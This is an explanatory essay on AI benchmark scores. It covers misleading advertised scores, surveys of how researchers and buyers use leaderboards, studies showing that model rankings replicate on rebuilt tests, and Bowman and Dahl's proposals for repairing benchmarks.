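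Neither company had advertised a score on a public benchmark. Their figures were more like Expert-SWE scores than SuperGLUE scores, because buyers had no shared test to check them against. The two cases show that accuracy claims can bring legal trouble, but not how a regulator would treat a correct benchmark score in a misleading advertisement. Under US law an advertisement can be deceptive even if every statement in it is literally true, so the Llama 4 post wouldn't be safe just because some version of Maverick scored 1417. A regulator would still have to show that the post was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to their choice. That is easier to show for a specific figure than for a phrase like "milestone toward general AI".

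### Why sellers should still publish scores

Without scores, buyers would have only the seller's assertions. The GPT-5.5 post, for example, quotes an engineer at Nvidia who compares losing access to the model to having "a limb amputated". The engineer may well have meant it, but nobody can check the claim, test a rival's model the same way or find out whether it would hold for an accounts department.

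Computer buyers used benchmarks long before AI companies did. Raji and colleagues trace the practice to the 1960s, when a firm called Auerbach published reports comparing computers on standard tasks, so that customers didn't have to weigh every feature of every machine. By 1976 benchmarking was fairly common in computing, and the US government came to use test programs to choose which computers to buy. Those customers needed machines for known jobs, such as managing files, so the results were easier to apply than a score for "language understanding".

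Published scores also help critics check companies' claims. Mollick and LMArena could expose the difference between the two versions of Maverick because Meta had published a score for one of them, and Marie could find the conflicting scores for Opus 5 because three companies had published them. In *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI says it also reports results with each release to track its models' progress, and that flawed tests can distort decisions about safety as well as sales.

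Sellers could easily publish the settings, the exact model version and the results by task, since they must already have them. Some of the launch posts above include part of this information in their footnotes. Publishing it all would have prevented the confusion over Maverick, and it would let a buyer with Spanish-speaking customers look up the model's Spanish results.

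## What researchers and buyers say about benchmark scores

A misleading score does harm only if somebody acts on it, and several research groups have used surveys and interviews to try to find out who does. These methods can show what people believe, what they usually do and what pressure they feel. They are much worse at showing whether a score changed a purchase or a research project, because people may not know, and few like to admit that an advertisement persuaded them.

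### What NLP researchers believe, and what they think others believe

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey on controversies in the field that Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran in May and June 2022. They advertised it on Twitter, on Slack, through the Association for Computational Linguistics' mailing list and with stickers at its conference. They also wrote personally to 568 prolific authors and promised a $10 charity donation for each response. The results cover 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at the association's venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion.

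One statement in the survey was "Currently, the field focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks." Respondents could choose one of four levels of agreement, none of them neutral, or decline to take a side. They then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. Of those who took a side, 88% agreed, but the average guess was 65%. The table compares these results with those for four other statements.

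| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on making models larger | 72% | 58% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Larger versions of existing methods will solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

The gap between what researchers believe and what they guess their colleagues believe could help explain how benchmarks steer research. A researcher who privately thinks benchmarks get too much attention, but expects reviewers to disagree, will probably keep chasing scores. Michael and colleagues similarly worry that young researchers might avoid a topic because they think the community doesn't value it, but they didn't ask whether anyone had done so.

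Part of the gap comes from the method, which pulls all the averages toward the middle. Respondents guessed by picking one of five ranges, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint. So no guess could count as more than 90%, and a respondent who had no idea and picked the middle range counted as guessing 50%. Still, an average of 65% means many respondents didn't expect the near-consensus the survey found.

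The respondents weren't typical of the field. Americans made up 58% of them but only 35% of the association's members, 73% worked in academia, and more than a third had heard of the survey on Twitter. People who were annoyed with the field's habits may also have been more likely to answer. The true figure for all NLP researchers could be well below 88%. Researchers can also agree that the field focuses too much on benchmarks and still find them indispensable.

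The complaint has spread beyond NLP. A panel report from AAAI (2025), a large society of AI researchers, concludes that evaluation focuses on benchmarks and gives too little attention to usability and transparency.

### What Reiter thinks leaderboard papers neglect

Ehud Reiter, an experienced researcher who works on systems that generate text, writes in his 2022 blog post *I dont like leaderboards* that he has seen "zillions" of papers reporting small gains on leaderboard tasks, very few of them worth reading. He complains that these papers do not address what users want, how to keep a system working as the world changes, or how to test software that gives a different output on each run. Leaderboards also mostly measure average performance, while many users need a guaranteed minimum, especially where safety is at stake.

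Reiter's oddest example is WeatherGov, a collection of weather forecasts that many such papers used. A rule-based program had written the forecasts, so researchers were building neural networks to imitate a simpler program that already existed, and he can't see why anyone would want that.

He exempts well-run shared tasks from his charge of poor science. In these tasks, entrants don't see the test data beforehand and someone else does the scoring. Wayne set up a similar arrangement at DARPA.

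Reiter is a good source on what the literature lacks, but he is more tentative about the cause, writing that he suspects "leaderboard fixation" is partly to blame. Studies of users' needs are also slow and require access to users, which would discourage academics even if no leaderboard existed. The field was also paying attention to such criticism. Reiter wrote the post while deciding whether to submit a paper to a special track at the association's 2023 conference that invited work on whether reported benchmark gains are meaningful.

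### Disagreeing about the task or about the test

Two researchers can distrust the same benchmark for different reasons. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) separates disagreement about what a task is from disagreement about how well a benchmark measures it. MNLI's creators, for example, disagreed with how SNLI had framed the task, because they thought that judging whether one sentence follows from another should involve many kinds of text, and SNLI used only one. People who agree on what makes a translation good may still disagree about whether BLEU measures it.

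Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 46 people who work with NLP systems, 32 of whom described themselves as academic researchers. The survey covered eight tasks, and participants rated the ones they knew on a scale of 1 to 6 for how clearly and consistently the field defines them, how good their datasets and metrics are, and how much progress the field has made on them. The task behind SNLI and MNLI, judging whether one sentence follows from another, was among the least clearly defined. Its clarity ratings ranged from 2 to 6, as did those for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative).

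Tasks with clearer definitions also tended to have better-rated benchmarks. Machine translation was an exception, with a fairly clear definition but poorly rated metrics. A better metric could therefore satisfy many critics of translation benchmarks, but a better metric for sentiment analysis wouldn't help much if people can't agree on what counts as positive.

The ratings are rough because few were below 4 and participants rated the benchmarks for each task as a group. The survey therefore can't show what they thought of SNLI or SQuAD in particular. Subramonian and colleagues also suggest that a benchmark can change how people understand a task. They argue that SQuAD shifted the common idea of question answering from searching for information to reading a given passage. If they are right, people may agree about a task partly because of its benchmark, so their agreement shouldn't count as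 independent support for that benchmark.

### Using rankings that one distrusts

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, most of them doctoral students, about how they choose language models. The researchers recruited participants through the University of Waterloo and through other participants, and the interviewer already knew some of them. Seven knew that companies can game fixed benchmarks, and several used rankings anyway. One described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a starting guess to revise after trying the models.

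Of the eight people Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed, only three described using a leaderboard to narrow their choice of model, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of their own colleagues. These counts don't support the paper's claim that all eight both distrusted leaderboards and kept using them. Leaderboards may still have influenced them indirectly, since a colleague who recommends a model may have found it in a ranking.

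All eight also preferred vote-based sites to fixed benchmarks. For some, this was a first impression formed from examples of both that the interviewer had shown them.

The three NLP researchers all said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best-scoring models, while the participants from human–computer interaction, systems and privacy felt no such pressure. Three people are too few to represent a field, but their answers agree with what Dehghani and colleagues, and Church and Kordoni, say about reviewing. One of the three responded by looking for areas that leaderboards cover poorly, so a popular benchmark can also push a researcher away from a crowded problem.

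It can be sensible to use a ranking one distrusts. Suppose a researcher has time to try three of 20 models. Three picked at random will include the best one for the job 15% of the time. If a leaderboard's top three include it 40% of the time, the researcher should start there, even though the best model usually won't be among them. If all the scores are ten points too high, the choice is unaffected because it depends only on the order.

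The argument holds only if the ranking is better than chance for the researcher's task. That is doubtful if, for example, the researcher needs a cheap model and the leaderboard ignores cost. Seven of the eight participants wanted leaderboards to show costs. The argument also no longer applies once the researcher can try every candidate.

### What product teams do with a score

In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they use benchmarks. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. The team recruited them through professional contacts, recommendations and posts on LinkedIn and X, and held the interviews by video in September 2024.

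All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed on whether a better score was enough. It often was for the academics, and one research team leader said that a paper which doesn't beat the benchmark "won't get published". People in product and policy work wanted to know whether a model was good enough to use, which a comparison doesn't show. An engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A law firm can't tell from those scores whether to rely on the models now or wait for one that scores 95%, and the answer might change if lawyers themselves scored 60%.

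Developers of speech recognition were happier with their benchmarks, because word error rate comes close to measuring what their users care about. They still wanted people to try the system.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that a bad score is more likely to stop a model than a good score is to get it released. One engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. If this is typical, inflated scores do less damage in product teams than critics fear, because a model with a high score still has to pass further checks.

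The interviews also contain evidence that scores carry more weight than this. Hardy and colleagues labelled ten passages in the transcripts as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing a result that influenced a decision, and two as describing a result that had no influence. These counts are of passages, not people, and some of the passages come from academics. But some people evidently do call a model ready to launch because of a benchmark, since one scientist who builds safety tests for a company gets "very nervous" when they do.

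Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may also have wanted to look competent. Saying that they look beyond benchmark scores would have helped them do so.

Many teams run their own checks, though these can be very informal. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of teams that build products on language models, reports that 12 participants begin with "vibe checks", in which they try the system and see what they like or dislike. One of them then turned these reactions into written criteria. Sellers can't easily rig a vibe check in advance, but two people may reach opposite conclusions from it, and a pleasant writing style could sway them as easily as it sways voters on Chatbot Arena.

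### What large companies say about buying

Ganhotra writes that companies use coding scores to decide which tools to buy, and illustrates the danger with an imaginary engineering director who reorganises a team around a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified. As evidence about real buyers, Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, who oversee their companies' technology.

This is apparently the survey that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The firm surveyed executives in 15 industries and spoke to more than two dozen buyers. It reports that companies increasingly use outside benchmarks such as LMArena's as an "initial filter", but not how many do. One buyer adds that "you still need to assess yourself" and that it is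 hard to choose without trials and employee feedback.

Ganhotra's summary that companies now routinely consider benchmark scores when choosing a model is therefore fair. The survey doesn't support the stronger claim that they base their purchases on the scores. Andreessen Horowitz also had a reason to stress the importance of LMArena's rankings, because it had led an investment in LMArena the month before.

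The firm repeated the survey with 100 senior executives at very large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). About 65% preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could, citing trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with their existing systems. Some OpenAI customers kept using older models because they "work well enough", regardless of how newer ones score. Executives who chose Anthropic for programming and data analysis cited rapid gains in its models' abilities. They may have learned of those gains from trials, launch posts or both.

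Andreessen Horowitz discloses that it has invested in OpenAI. It also says the sample wasn't random and may over-represent companies that are ahead in using AI. Those companies are probably also the best able to test a model themselves.

Neither survey can show what buyers would have chosen without the scores. Researchers could test this by giving buyers the same product descriptions with and without benchmark results and comparing their choices. Purchase records might also help, for instance by showing whether orders for Llama 4 Maverick fell after LMArena ranked the released version.

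### When doubt doesn't protect a buyer

Buyers can be unsure what a benchmark score means and still follow it, although those who discount scores should be harder to mislead through marketing. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), Samson, Gornishka and colleagues interviewed 18 people who work for the City of Amsterdam, from data scientists to policymakers, about how they choose language models. Most found raw scores impossible to interpret, and even technical staff didn't know benchmarks such as MMLU. They said seeing raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the top-scoring model and overlook others that might work just as well and suit the city's values better.

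The interviewees were predicting their own behaviour, and nobody observed what they chose. But their admission is more embarrassing than most that people make in such interviews, which is a reason to believe it.

Samson and colleagues responded with an overview of more than 30 models. It replaces scores for factual accuracy and honesty with ratings from 1 to 5, and shows them alongside bias, energy use and cost. No model was best at everything. The coarse ratings keep readers from overinterpreting a half-point lead in score, although two nearly equal models can still get different ratings if a cutoff falls between them.

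A buyer who runs careful trials can still miss the best model by using scores to choose which models to try. Suppose a company tries the top three models on a leaderboard, and one of them is there only because its developer published the luckiest of many versions. The company may well discover during the trial that this model is worse than its score suggested, but it won't learn that the fourth-place model, which it never tried, would have been the best of all.

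Such a mistake can be hard to undo. One executive in the 2025 survey said that changing models now takes a lot of engineering time because the company had written pages of instructions specifically for OpenAI's. Large companies can limit the damage by using several suppliers. In the 2026 survey, which covered only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, 81% were using or testing at least three model families. A small firm that picks one model from the top of a list has less protection.

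## Evidence that benchmarks still work

A buyer who uses a leaderboard to decide which models to try needs it to put the better models near the top, even if the scores themselves are inaccurate. Several research groups have checked whether popular benchmarks rank models correctly, often by building a new test the same way as the old one and running the same models on both. The table uses made-up scores to show the usual result.

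| Model | Old test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 84 | 8 |
| B | 88 | 79 | 9 |
| C | 81 | 71 | 10 |
| D | 70 | 58 | 12 |

The old test's 92% overstated how many such questions model A would get right, but the test correctly ranked A above B. This is ranking replication, in which models keep their order on a new test although their scores change. A's score also dropped the least, so the drops don't suggest that it reached first place by fitting the old test.

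### Rebuilt image tests

ImageNet was an obvious place to look for this kind of fitting, because researchers had competed on the same images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions and tested models from about a decade of research.

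Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, which cancelled about five years of progress, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order hardly changed. AlexNet ranked 64th on both versions of ImageNet. The old leader slipped to third, although it and the new leader both scored 72.2%. In percent, a model's accuracy on the new ImageNet test was close to

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

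so a lead of ten points on the old test became a lead of about eleven on the new one.

Overfitting doesn't easily explain this drop. Later models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images, yet they lost slightly less than earlier ones. Chance can't explain it either, since it accounts for only about one point with 10,000 new images. Recht and colleagues think their images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models scored almost as well as on the original test. This explanation leaves the ranking intact, but it is a problem for anyone who quotes the scores, because careful researchers who followed the same procedure produced a test on which models scored more than ten points lower.

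### Public and private scores on Kaggle

A rebuilt test may be harder or easier than the original. Kaggle contests mostly avoid this problem because the organisers randomly split a single test set into public and private parts. Scores on the public part appear on the leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al.) compared the two scores in 120 contests. Each contest had at least 1,000 submissions, and the largest had over 35,000.

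In most of the 34 contests that used accuracy as the metric, the average public and private scores differed by less than two points. Five contests had larger gaps, with public scores that were too high. One of these hadn't split its data properly, three had a public or private test set of about 200 examples or fewer, and one had drawn all its test data from seven people.

Even heavy reuse of a small test did little to distort scores in one speech recognition contest. Entrants made 24,263 submissions against a public test of only 3,171 examples, yet the top tenth of submissions scored slightly better on the private part than on the public one. In theory, an entrant could gain many points on the public test by submitting random answers and using the scores to improve them, but the entrants evidently didn't use any method that effective.

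Roelofs and colleagues did find mild overfitting in some contests, mostly among the top submissions and usually by less than a point. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to guard against it. Many language benchmarks are smaller than that, including GLUE's RTE, with about 3,000 examples, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500.

They also compared scores and left out ranks, because tiny random differences can reshuffle a crowded leaderboard. A bad result for one team is therefore compatible with their findings. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on data about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in which the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. That team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic and concludes that public leaderboards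 are easy to overfit. But several of its examples are the contests with the largest average gaps between public and private scores, so they can't show how common the problem is.

### New questions for SQuAD

The best evidence of this kind about language comes from Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They collected new questions about Wikipedia paragraphs using the same procedure that produced SQuAD. SQuAD's leaderboard required developers to upload their whole system, so the researchers could run more than 100 entries exactly as submitted.

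After nearly four years of competition, F1 scores on the old and new questions differed by only 1.5 points on average. Gains on the new questions also didn't level off among the later, higher-scoring models, as they should have if developers had mainly been fitting the old ones.

Miller and colleagues then repeated the exercise with other kinds of text. They also answered about 1,000 questions on each test themselves, after practising on 500.

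| Source of the text | Average drop, models | Average drop, people | Points gained per point gained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

On the original questions, the best models did about as well as the researchers, but on product reviews the researchers did far better. A shop that believed headlines about machines reading as well as people would have badly overestimated how well a model could read its customers' reviews. It would probably still have chosen well by taking the model with the best SQuAD score, since SQuAD scores accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the reviews.

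A leaderboard for text search held up less well. When *MS MARCO* (2021) tested the entries on private queries, the top entry came third or fourth on average, depending on the metric. There were only 45 private queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, so the lower rank could be bad luck.

### A benchmark built to be different

Critics of steering want to know whether another benchmark would have favoured other methods, and new tests built the same way as the old ones can't show that. To investigate, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it, except in size. Its 1,000 categories, with 1,000 images each, are arbitrary and don't overlap with ImageNet's. Software chose the images from the web by their captions, and nobody checked the labels.

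They trained nine well-known network designs on this data from scratch, from AlexNet to recent ones. They fixed the same tuning budget for every design in advance, so that they couldn't keep adjusting the training until the expected order appeared. The designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet. The scores were much lower, at about 40% for AlexNet and 60% for the best design, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet, but the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

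Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that researchers competing on ImageNot would have recognised the same advances. That seems right for these nine designs, but Salaudeen and Hardt chose them for their influence, which came largely from doing well on ImageNet. A design that did badly on ImageNet but would have done well on ImageNot could hardly be among the nine, because nobody had a reason to develop it.

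Both datasets also use the same task, naming what is in a picture. Replacing GLUE with tasks of another kind would be a bigger change, and even a different selection of SuperGLUE's tasks can change which model ranks first. Salaudeen and Hardt also cite work by Kornblith and colleagues in which image model rankings didn't replicate cleanly on some smaller and older datasets.

### Why the order survives

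In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt lists the usual complaints about benchmarks and adds, "All of this is true." He still defends benchmarks because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, although scores don't, even between similar datasets. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

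Hardt admits that nobody planned this. Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but researchers put them online. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks it worked mostly by luck. Still, he and others have found some reasons why model rankings hold up.

One is that wrong labels do less harm to a ranking than to a score. Suppose a share e of the labels on a yes/no test is wrong at random. A model whose true accuracy is a then scores

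a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

With 20% of the labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 74%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 68%. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from ten points to six, but the better model is still ahead. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof by Hardt's group that when labellers are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect one label per example. The effort saved by not checking each label can go into labelling more examples.

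The argument depends on errors affecting all models equally. In SWE-bench Verified they do not, because the faulty tests favour models that have memorised the original fixes.

Developers may also be following the Ladder in effect, as Blum and Hardt suggested, and so learning little about the hidden labels. Roelofs and colleagues cite another explanation, that models resemble one another. On a test of 10,000 questions, the gap between two models with 80% accuracy and unrelated mistakes has a standard error of about 0.57 points. If one model is right and the other wrong on only 5% of the questions, the standard error falls to about 0.22 points, because the remaining questions don't affect the gap.

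### Whether this holds for language models

Hardt himself doubts that language models inherit this stability. Every ImageNet entrant trained on the same images, whereas developers of language models choose their own training text and usually keep it secret. "A worse model may have simply crammed better for the test," he writes. Averaging many tasks also makes rankings less stable.

Zhang and colleagues' newly written arithmetic problems allow a rough check of whether benchmark rankings hold. Eight of the models they tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-3 Medium, Mistral Large, Math-Shepherd, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 8B and Yi-6B) form 28 pairs, and 26 of those pairs kept their order on the new problems. In the other two, Mistral Large overtook Phi-3 Medium and Claude 3 Opus overtook Math-Shepherd.

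The order mostly stayed the same because the models' old scores ranged from 44% to 93%, so losses of up to eight points couldn't change it much. The top models on a current benchmark may be only a point or two apart, and the same losses could easily change which one ranks first.

Agreement between different benchmarks is a harder test. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, but Wang and Heckel found that they rank the same models quite differently. The two rankings became much more alike after equal preparation, in which each model practises on the task before the test. GSM8K and its variant GSM-Plus agreed both before and after preparation. Differences in preparation therefore apparently caused some of the disagreement between GSM8K and MathQA. This gives some support to Hardt's recommendation of equal preparation, but the evidence covers only two pairs of mathematics tests. The method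 also ranks models by what they can do after practice, which may not help a buyer who will use them as they are.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* shows how secret choices of training data could make benchmarks disagree. The researchers chose training text to resemble each of ten benchmarks in turn, and each resulting dataset came first or tied for first on the benchmark it was chosen for. Text chosen for ARC-Easy, a science test, also raised scores on MMLU, while text chosen for Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, lowered them. Two equally capable companies could therefore score differently on MMLU because they had chosen training data for different tests.

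In the same experiments, choosing text to resemble a varied set of other benchmarks raised the average on the ten from 56.0 to 60.9, while choosing text to resemble code from GitHub lowered it to 52.3. Targeting many benchmarks at once therefore improved the models on ten that had not been targeted, though these were still benchmarks rather than everyday work.

Agreement with what users want is harder to measure. ArenaHard's rankings closely match Chatbot Arena's votes, but ArenaHard takes its questions from Arena visitors. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) proposes a more general method, which weights benchmarks to reproduce judgments about which of two models is better, instead of weighting them equally. The experiments use results from 4,364 models and count how often the weighted score ranks a pair of models correctly. This could make an old benchmark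 more useful to a particular group of users, but no weighting can reveal an ability that none of the questions test.

### Bowman and Dahl's case for repair

A ranking can be stable even if the test measures the wrong ability. When SNLI's crowdworkers wrote false sentences, they often used words like "nobody", which a model could use to identify those sentences as false. New workers given the same instructions would probably do the same, so a model that relied on those words would keep its rank on the new test. Rebuilding a test with the same method can therefore expose memorised answers, but not flaws in the method.

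Bowman and Dahl (2021) take such flaws seriously but still want to keep ordinary benchmarks. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, they set out four criteria that they believed no benchmark for a broad and difficult language task then met.

Their first criterion is validity, meaning that if one system clearly beats another on the benchmark, it should also be better at the task itself. The test therefore has to cover the full range of language in its field and contain no clues that would let a system without the skill score nearly as well as people.

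They also ask for labels that are correct and unambiguous. Most American English speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but some people, including regulators, have said it does. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of the examples in several datasets of this kind are significantly ambiguous. A model can learn from the training examples which answer annotators usually give, and then outscore any person who gives an honest opinion. Ambiguity may therefore do more harm to claims that models outperform people than to the ranking of models.

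The third criterion is statistical power, meaning enough examples, or hard enough ones, to detect a difference that matters. A few thousand examples can usually detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% also removes one error in twenty, but Bowman and Dahl say that detecting it takes about 100 times as much data. That may be too pessimistic, because it holds only if the share of questions that exactly one system gets right is the same in both cases, and that share normally shrinks as scores approach 100%. If it is ten times smaller, about ten times as much data is enough.

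Finally, a benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and not reward them. Ordinary text is full of stereotypes, so a system can score higher by relying on them. Bowman and Dahl suggest attaching separate tests of bias to the main benchmark.

They prefer repair mainly because the popular alternative has worse incentives. Some researchers wanted to replace fixed tests with questions that people write to fool a particular model, keeping only those it gets wrong. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail a different 10 of 100 questions. On a test made of the old model's ten failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 100%, although they are equally good. Such a test also leaves out any skill that the old model had already mastered. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* also cites another proof by Hardt's group, which shows that progress can stall after a few rounds on benchmarks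 that keep collecting new failures.

Bowman and Dahl warn that without trusted shared tests, specialists could choose test conditions that hide a lack of progress, and newcomers would be discouraged from contributing. Pierce made a similar complaint about speech recognition in 1969, before the field had shared tests.

### Old failures and current models

Critics can also mislead readers about what AI can do. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects papers that describe the failures of old models as if current ones shared them. In 2017, Jia and Liang automatically altered SQuAD passages in a way that fooled models but not people. The best model's F1 score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the altered passages, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a weakness of "current deep learning systems".

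Slow publication makes this worse. Bowman sampled ten analyses of language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. On SuperGLUE's pronoun task, BERT did slightly worse than chance when it had few examples to learn from, while DeBERTa reached 96%.

Bowman agrees that hype is harmful, but thinks understating what models can do weakens researchers' warnings. A company that can see its system working will stop listening to people who insist it understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they are right about its biases. Underclaiming also leaves society less prepared for systems that work well.

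Much of the best-known evidence against benchmarks also needs careful interpretation. BERT's score of 0% on sentences that swap subject and object is still good evidence that MNLI could miss a serious flaw, but it isn't evidence that a 2026 model has that flaw.

### A test made of paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly a benchmark score can go out of date. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at high effort, more than 16 times the 2025 figure.

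The index measures whether an agent can finish a whole job, which high scores on well-defined tasks evidently did not predict well. In autumn 2025, the best agent failed more than 97% of its projects, while the best models already solved about three-quarters or more of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The index also still has room to separate the leading models, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21% each in Anthropic's comparison. Its scores are meaningful even without a ranking, because each point represents one project in a hundred done to a professional standard.

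Buyers can't predict their own results from a benchmark alone. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that every conclusion from a benchmark needs extra assumptions, and that stronger conclusions need more of them. The paper accepts that ImageNet rankings show progress in image classification, but not that ImageNet error rates apply elsewhere. To choose a system, buyers also need to know that the test matches their task and that the metric reflects how serious each kind of mistake is for them. In weather forecasting, for example, common metrics give too little weight to missed storms, so the top-ranked model may be the wrong choice for an agency that issues storm warnings.

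A company thinking of giving its freelance work to Fable 5.2 can't tell from the 41.3% which of its projects will succeed, and those projects may be easier or harder than the ones in the index. It needs to know which kinds of project fail, because a failed logo might waste an hour while a failed set of building plans might lead to a lawsuit. If nobody at the company can tell good work from bad, it will also have to pay a professional to check every project, including the ones the agent got right.
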